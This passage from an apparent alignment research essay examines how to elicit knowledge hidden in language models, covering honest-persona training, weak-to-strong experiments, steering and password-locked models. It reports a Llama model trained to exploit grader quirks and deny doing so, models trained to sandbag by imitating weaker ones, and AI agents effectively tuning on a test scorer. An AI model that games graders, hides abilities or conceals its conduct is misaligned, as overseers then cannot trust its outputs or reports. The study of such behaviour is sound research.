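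Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the method. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on chat replies, with a 4-billion-parameter student and a half-billion-parameter teacher, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and recovered 97%.

The agents' best methods relied heavily on signals from the student itself. One, which recovered 93%, trained a probe by contrast-consistent search and gave the teacher's labels more weight where the probe agreed with them. It then rewarded the student for preferring the same reply whichever one came first. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* reports that most of its baselines recovered only around 20%. One of those baselines was a highly optimised prompt with no training, but the prompt came from work on Anthropic's own base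 models, whereas the student was a Qwen model.

The 97% is probably higher than an overseer could expect. The agents could submit unlimited attempts to a scoring system that held the correct labels, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test. The best method also recovered 94% on checking mathematics but 47% on checking code. On the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, one of the top methods improved the score by half a point, which could be noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited that model's own preferences badly, because they had it choose between replies in a single token without reasoning first.

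These percentages compare a student with its teacher, so none of them measures the elicitation gap. A student can far outperform a poor teacher even when a good persona prompt would have elicited everything the student knows.

### A second character that needed training

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing a persona against training. In *Split Personality Training*, they trained an "honest persona" to review what a model had just written. The persona is stored in a small set of added weights that switch on only after the model finishes answering, so it can't affect the answer.

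Their main test used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in how its answers were graded, and never to admit it. For example, it would mention the populations of countries because its grader supposedly liked that. Dietz and colleagues had three reviewers sort answers that used such tricks from answers that didn't:

| Reviewer | Tricks detected (%) | Clean answers passed (%) |
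|---|---|---|
| Same model, prompted only | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1 | 98.3 |
| Same model with the trained persona | 96.6 | 95.3 |

In one version of the prompt, the model says that its personality has changed and that it is now free to review itself honestly. This is in effect a persona prompt. The model admitted nothing in response to such prompts without the added weights, but its overall accuracy with them was 96%. This model had been drilled to deny the tricks, so the zero is not typical of language models, but it shows that a model can hold information that it reveals when trained into a character and not when only prompted into one.

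Some of the success may come from reading the answer as an outsider would, because an ordinary Llama caught almost half of the tricks that way. But the trained persona often named the invented quirk, which an outsider couldn't have known. The persona may have identified the quirk in the answer using what the model had learned about its grader, rather than by recalling why it wrote the answer.

The choice of training examples matters for the same reason. If an outside reviewer could have written them, imitating that reviewer is the easiest thing for the persona to learn. Dietz and colleagues therefore had another model write the reviews with information an outsider would lack, including whether a hidden instruction had encouraged the misbehaviour. When they left every topic related to gaming the grader out of training, accuracy was still 96%. However, the persona was very bad at spotting made-up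 statistics unless it had trained on that topic. They suggest that a model may invent a number without registering that it is false, so even an honest persona would have nothing to report.

### Facts and disputes

Restoring the context works for a Wikipedia fact because the original text went on to state the answer. For a contested question, different texts state different answers. Even a faithfully restored opening of an essay by someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient will lead the model to that writer's conclusion. An overseer would already have to know which writer was right to choose the right text.

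Thinking carries over better to disputed questions, since a model can use it to compare arguments as well as to search its memory. But the facts it recalls can be false, and people in a dispute may disagree about those facts too. *Thinking to Recall* tested questions with short, settled answers, where a search engine could check each step.

Weak-to-strong training comes closer to testing judgment when the task is to choose the better of two chat replies. But a perfect score on this task means that the student does as well as the same model trained on correct labels. Calculating the score requires those labels, so the experiment can't show that the student judges better than whoever supplied them.

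The honest persona reported on the model's own conduct, and the model had information about that conduct that its reviewers lacked. An honest persona could also say which of two research plans the model prefers, but that preference might be no better than anyone else's at predicting which plan will succeed. If the model has never worked out which plan is better, it has no stored answer for these methods to recover.

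## Experiments that would tell the three explanations apart

To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to know how accurate the writers of the training text were and the best accuracy that any elicitation method can reach. Persona experiments don't provide either figure. Five proposed experiments could provide them. Researchers have run parts of each, but nobody appears to have run any of them in full.

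| Experiment | Ceiling | Missing knowledge | Hidden knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prompts before and after post-training | The prompt helps the base model, and the gain shrinks during post-training | The same, but accuracy levels off at or below the best writers | The prompt helps little at any stage, though other methods do better |
| Every method on the same questions | All methods score about the same, possibly above the writers | All methods score about the same, at or below the writers | Some method clearly beats the best persona |
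| Synthetic writers | The default answer already includes any unstated conclusion the model can reach | No method recovers conclusions that no writer stated | Some method recovers conclusions that asking for a better writer misses |
| Steering towards expertise | Neither steering nor prompting helps the finished assistant much | The same | Steering helps clearly more than prompting |
| Judgments whose truth arrives later | No method beats the default, which may beat human experts | No method beats the best human experts | Some method beats the best persona |

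The ceiling and missing-knowledge columns differ mainly in how the model compares with the people who wrote its training text. For exam questions, researchers would have to estimate those writers' accuracy by testing human experts, which is imperfect because people who write textbooks can look things up.

### Expert prompts before and after post-training

If post-training already provides the gain from an expert label, the label should help a base model more than the assistant built from it. Testing this requires a base model and several checkpoints saved during its post-training. Each version answers the same questions after an expert persona, after an irrelevant persona, and after a neutral passage of equal length, such as a description of the question format.

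The irrelevant persona matters because post-training may also make personas more disruptive. Hu and colleagues found that models trained more heavily to follow system prompts lost more accuracy on MMLU when given a persona. An expert persona's advantage over no persona could therefore shrink for reasons unrelated to a ceiling. This disruption should have less effect on its advantage over an irrelevant persona. Researchers should average over many irrelevant personas, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that a single irrelevant detail can lower a model's score by almost 30 points.

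The format of the questions could also distort the results. Villuri and colleagues put their logic questions to a 0.6-billion-parameter model. In plain text, the output margin had an AUC of 0.91 in the base version but only 0.60 in the post-trained version. The post-trained version reached 0.89 in its usual dialogue format, so testing only in plain text would wrongly suggest that post-training had destroyed the ability. It is safer to test each checkpoint in both formats and compare prompts only within a format.

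Researchers could use a layperson persona to help check whether the base model responds to descriptions of knowledge at all. They could also add a label that training has associated with reliable text, such as the trivia site's address that helped a base model in the study by Gao and colleagues.

The ceiling explanation would lose support if the expert persona clearly improved the finished assistant's performance. The missing-knowledge explanation would lose support if an assistant scored well above the best human experts. The hidden-knowledge explanation is harder to test this way, because the prompts might fail to draw out the same knowledge at every checkpoint. It would lose support if the expert persona raised a model's accuracy to the best level achieved by any other method.

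Hu and colleagues have already compared matched and mismatched personas, and personas of three lengths, but only on models that had finished post-training.

### How many questions a small gain needs

Suppose that on 6% of questions only the expert persona leads to the right answer, and on 4% only the neutral passage does. The two prompts then disagree in correctness on 10% of questions, and the persona gains 2 points. If d is the share of questions on which they disagree and g is the gain, the number of questions needed is roughly

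n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With d = 0.10 and g = 0.02, this is 7.84 × 0.0996 / 0.0004, or about 1,950 questions with one answer to each prompt. The formula assumes that both prompts face the same questions, much as Ji and colleagues ran each of their open-ended tasks with and without a persona.

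GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so an experiment on it would detect a 2-point gain only about one time in seven. The gain would have to be about 6 points to be detected 80% of the time.

Smaller gains take many more questions to detect, about 7,800 for a gain of 1 point. Showing that a gain fell by 2 points between the base model and the assistant takes about 3,900 questions if the two gains vary independently, since both are uncertain. A null result from 1,950 questions is still useful, because if the persona adds nothing, there is an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval will exclude a gain of 2 points.

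The calculation also treats the questions as independent. Villuri and colleagues built their 1,200 logic questions from 30 argument structures, and results on questions with the same structure tend to be correlated, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole structures. A set of 1,950 questions made from a few templates could give an estimate no more precise than one from far fewer independent questions.

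### Every method on the same questions

The most direct way to measure the elicitation gap is to try every method on one set of questions. A researcher would compare the default answer, the answer under the best persona, the output margin, a probe's verdict, the answer after thinking and the answer after light fine-tuning. Villuri and colleagues did much of this with their smallest model on the logic questions:

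| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Default answer | 50.0 |
| Output margin with a new threshold | 81.0 |
| Four worked examples | 81.4 |
| Probe | 89.8 |
| Long thinking | 90.2 |

Letting the model think was as accurate as the probe, so a user could reach that accuracy without access to the model's activations. However, the model may have worked out the answers from scratch while thinking. The comparison did not include an expert persona or fine-tuning. Adding a persona would take only one more run through the 1,200 questions.

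Each method should have access to the same labelled questions. If a probe trains on 500 of them, the researcher can use the same 500 to choose the best of many personas, then score both methods on new questions. Choosing the persona after seeing the final scores would repeat the problem with the best-of-162 result. The researcher should also combine the persona with thinking, so that a persona without thinking isn't compared with an assistant that thinks before answering.

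If a method clearly beat the best persona without teaching the model anything, that would be evidence against both the ceiling and the missing-knowledge explanations. If every method scored about the same, that would be evidence against the hidden-knowledge explanation, but only to the extent that these methods could have revealed hidden knowledge if there were any.

Researchers can check this on models that they know have a hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of it. MMLU took a few hundred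 examples, perhaps because its single-letter answers convey much less than a full solution.

If a set of methods fails on an ordinary model, that failure means little unless the same methods can unlock a model whose knowledge is locked behind a password. Even then, the locked knowledge may be easier to reach than knowledge that a model fails to use for some natural reason.

### Teaching or eliciting

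If fine-tuning raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the information behind the extra correct answers may already have been in the model, or the model may have learned it from the labels. Supervised probes have the same problem.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes elicitation as making accessible behaviour more likely, and creation as extending what the model can reach. The type of training doesn't show which has happened, because good demonstrations can convey something new and reinforcement learning may only strengthen what a model already does. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompts. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator can reveal an ability to translate, whereas putting a French–English dictionary in the prompt supplies one.

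One remedy is to use very few labels, because eliciting an ability seems to take much less information than teaching it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the useful information that a model absorbs from n training examples as

excess description length = Σ (loss on each example before training on it) − n × (average loss of the finished model on fresh examples)

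where the loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the right answer.

Two models might both start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of one bit per question, and end up perfect. One guesses on two examples and is right from then on, so it has absorbed 2 bits. The other's loss falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 1,000 examples, so it absorbs about 500 bits. Both went from 50% to 100% accuracy, but the first model probably had the skill already. Training on random labels can check the measure: it can't reduce the loss on fresh examples, so the number of bits absorbed should stay near zero however long the training lasts.

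Donoway and colleagues also report turning a case of teaching into one of eliciting. When they first taught a model the underlying skill, such as multiplication, the information it needed for the target task fell by a factor of 10 to 100. According to *Bits That Count*, a single example can often produce a large share of a model's best performance if the model already has the ability. Researchers can also limit how many of the model's parameters change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one.

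A small number of labels doesn't rule out teaching, because one example can teach a simple rule. Testing on held-out topics helps, because a model that gets better at chemistry after fine-tuning on history questions can't have learned the chemistry from the labels. Joshi and colleagues left whole categories of questions out of their truthfulness training, and answers in those categories improved almost as much as when training covered every category. Training on 20% of the questions worked as well as training on 80%.

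Even then, the model may have learned a habit that raises scores on every topic, such as answering "no" to questions that sound misleading. A control model that lacks the knowledge would show how much such a habit contributes. A researcher could invent several hundred facts, train one copy of a model on documents that state them, and train another copy on unrelated documents. Both copies would then get the same few labels. Suppose accuracy on the unlabeled facts rises from 50% to 80% in the informed copy and from 50% to 58% in the control. About 22 of the 30 points then depended on what the informed copy had read. The same comparison works for probes. The comparison is imperfect because background knowledge may both supply answers and help a model learn faster from labels.

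### Synthetic writers and conclusions that none of them states

Researchers can know synthetic writers' accuracy exactly because they decide what each writer knows. In the proposed experiment, writers who are 40%, 60% or 80% accurate describe an invented world, and each document states its writer's accuracy. Some conclusions follow from combining facts that different writers report, but no writer states those conclusions. After training a model on these documents, researchers ask it for a document by a writer who is 95% accurate. They then check its accuracy on both the facts the original writers stated and the conclusions none of them stated.

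Abreu and colleagues have built much of what this test needs. In one experiment, each simulated expert knew one cluster of invented facts, and the test questions combined facts from two clusters. A one-billion-parameter model recalled the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly, compared with the 20% that guessing from simple associations between names and relations would have scored. More varied wording in the training text raised the score to 37%. When the model wrote out the linking fact before answering, it scored over 60%, so it often had both facts but failed to combine them when it answered directly. The experiment did not test asking the model for a better writer.

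There is other evidence that models can draw conclusions from scattered text. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), fine-tuned models could state, without writing out any reasoning, information that their training examples only implied. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites findings that models absorb more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones when other training data supports the reliable sources and contradicts the rest.

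In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking for a better judge than any in the training data. They fine-tuned a model on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for an "UNBIASED" answer, a label not used in training. The model treated opposing sides even-handedly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.4% for a model trained with shuffled labels. But the original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the label recovered only part of the even-handedness that was lost.

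In a second experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rightly contradicting the user earned a reward of 1, while wrongly agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the judge was. The model saw a label giving the judge's suggestibility. When Harris and colleagues specified a judge with no suggestibility after training, accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 48.4% after training with shuffled labels and 52.6% before training. Results varied widely across runs because the model learned to use the label in only six of nine.

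Naming a better judge improved accuracy, but a model of that size can presumably add single digits already. In training, the less suggestible judges also rewarded honesty more than agreement, so the perfect judge continued a pattern the model had already seen, and the right answer was of a kind that some judges had rewarded. A harder test would ask for conclusions that the training texts don't state. A still harder one would give every writer the same false belief, as most doctors once had about ulcers, and have them report observations that contradict it.

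Researchers would need a version with shuffled skill labels, and a control model that never saw one of the two facts behind each conclusion. If any method recovered the unstated conclusions more often than guessing would, and more often than it did in the control model, the strict missing-knowledge explanation would be wrong in this invented world. The ceiling explanation would fail if asking for the better writer clearly beat the default answer. The hidden-knowledge explanation would lose support if no other method recovered more conclusions than asking for the better writer did.

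### Steering towards expertise

An expert prompt might fail because of its wording, even if the model could play a better expert. Steering avoids this problem by changing the model's activations directly, as the chess skill vector did. A researcher could build an expertise vector from the difference between a model's activations on strong and weak answers to the same questions. They could then compare the gain from adding this vector with the gain from an expert prompt.

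Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025), in *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, made vectors for 29 roles, such as chemist and economist, in seven post-trained models. They averaged each model's activations over 128 requests that someone in the role might make, then subtracted the average for ordinary requests. They report that adding these vectors improved accuracy on related MMLU questions, and conclude that steering has more effect than persona prompts.

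However, a vector built from the questions a chemist might ask could represent the topic of chemistry rather than skill at it. Potertì and colleagues also used the same questions to choose the best layer and position for each vector and to score it. For each steering strength, they chose from roughly 200 combinations, and some subjects had only 200 questions. If steering changed the correctness of 10% of answers at random, the best of 200 independent attempts would appear to gain about 6 points. Nearby layers tend to behave alike, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Choosing the settings on separate questions would remove it.

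Steering can also raise accuracy just by changing how the answer begins. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a vector at a model's last layer raised accuracy mainly by making opening words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Starting the answer with those words, without the vector, produced about three quarters of the gain. A fair test would therefore compare steering with the opening words alone, a random vector of the same size and a vector for the topic.

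*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) steered base models with 5 to 15 vectors each. Each vector induced a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result, and a reasoning model trained from the same base determined when to apply it. On mathematics problems, this closed about 76% of the gap between base models and reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap for models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The base models seem to have already been able to perform most of the steps that reinforcement learning uses, although the steered models also benefited from the reasoning models' timing. It is an open question whether steering could do the same for expertise in a subject.

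If steering an assistant clearly beat the best expert prompt on fresh questions, that would count against the ceiling and missing-knowledge explanations. If steering didn't beat the prompt, that would be weaker evidence against the hidden-knowledge explanation, because steering can miss an ability the model has. *The Elicitation Game* tested several methods on models with abilities hidden behind a password, and found that fine-tuning worked best and steering wasn't effective.

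### Judgments whose truth arrives later

Exam questions can't measure how well a model judges when experts may be wrong. In the proposed experiment, human experts and a model receive the same information and commit to answers before anyone in the study knows the truth. They might predict which drug trial will succeed or which of two research projects will produce the stronger result. The organisers could wait for the answers to some questions and withhold the answers to others, for example by using finished experiments whose results are still unpublished.

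The model would answer under four conditions: by default, as the best expert, after thinking, and after fine-tuning on questions that have already resolved. A probe would give another answer. The experts' scores would serve as a proxy for the writers' accuracy. The organisers would have to freeze the model before any results appeared and give it the same search access as the experts.

Earlier studies used only parts of this design. Schoenegger and colleagues asked about future events but had only 100 questions, and Baig and colleagues measured agreement with researchers instead of how the projects turned out.

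The most interesting questions are those that most experts get wrong, but picking them out afterwards would be misleading. If they had yes-or-no answers, random guessing would get about half of them right, while most experts would, by definition, be wrong on each one. A fairer test is whether adding the model's answers to the experts' improves accuracy across the whole set of questions.

The missing-knowledge explanation would lose support if the model beat the best experts who had the same information. The ceiling explanation would lose support if another method beat both the default answer and the best persona. The hidden-knowledge explanation would lose support if no method beat the best persona on a large enough set of questions, which could mean thousands because outcomes depend partly on luck.

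### An invented set of results

Suppose a researcher uses 2,000 science questions and chooses every setting on separate questions. One set of labels, taken from other subjects, serves to fine-tune both the assistant and a control model that has read very little science. All the figures are invented:

| Who answers, and how | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best group of human experts | 68 |
| Base model, neutral passage | 58 |
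| Base model, expert persona | 63 |
| Assistant, neutral passage | 70 |
| Assistant, expert persona | 70.5 |
| Assistant, output margin corrected for letter bias | 72 |
| Assistant, probe | 76 |
| Assistant, thinking | 77 |
| Assistant, fine-tuned on 50 labels | 78 |
| Control model, neutral passage | 45 |
| Control model, fine-tuned on the same 50 labels | 47 |

The persona raises the base model's score by 5 points and the assistant's by half a point, as the ceiling explanation predicts. The assistant also outscores the experts. A researcher with only these results would probably accept the ceiling explanation.

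But the fine-tuned assistant scores 7.5 points higher than the best persona. Even if exactly one of the two is correct on 20% of questions, the margin of error is only about 2 points. The same labels raised the control model's score by just 2 points, so most of the assistant's 8-point gain probably came from knowledge it already had. This supports the hidden-knowledge explanation. Post-training made the default answers as good as any this expert prompt could elicit, but the model was still capable of better ones.

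If the control had also gained 8 points, the fine-tuning result would not have been evidence of hidden knowledge. The remaining evidence would have been the probe, which might also have learned from its labels, and thinking, which might have produced new answers instead of recalling old ones.

The results don't show whether another persona could reach 78%, or whether the model knows any of the remaining 22% of answers. If the experts are a fair substitute for the training writers, the writers' ignorance can't explain the assistant's overall score, but it could still limit the assistant on particular questions.

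### When nobody can check the answer

Measuring the elicitation gap requires knowing the right answers. For example, if nobody can tell whether a plan for controlling an advanced AI would work, researchers can't directly measure how much better a model's judgment of the plan could be.

Researchers can still limit how large the accuracy gap between two methods could be by counting how often they disagree. When two methods disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If a probe and an expert persona disagree on 3% of such questions, neither can be more than 3 points more accurate than the other. If they disagree on 20%, the gap could be up to 20 points in either direction. This limit doesn't apply to methods that nobody has tried, and two methods that always agree may make all the same mistakes.

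Applying results from checkable questions to other questions assumes that they carry over. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing methods on data with the same difficulties as the intended use. For example, an overseer who wants to catch rare misconduct may have few or no examples of it. When Canavan and colleagues trained unsupervised methods to recognise malicious computer commands using data that was 99% or 100% safe, the methods often did even worse than with balanced data. Testing with balanced data alone would have overstated their reliability.

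Fine-tuning is also less reliable when nobody can provide good answers to learn from. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on answers from a weaker model. The locked models became more accurate than the weaker model, but less accurate than they were with the password. The researchers could measure that shortfall because they had the password and an answer key. An overseer with neither would not know how far the model still was from its full accuracy.
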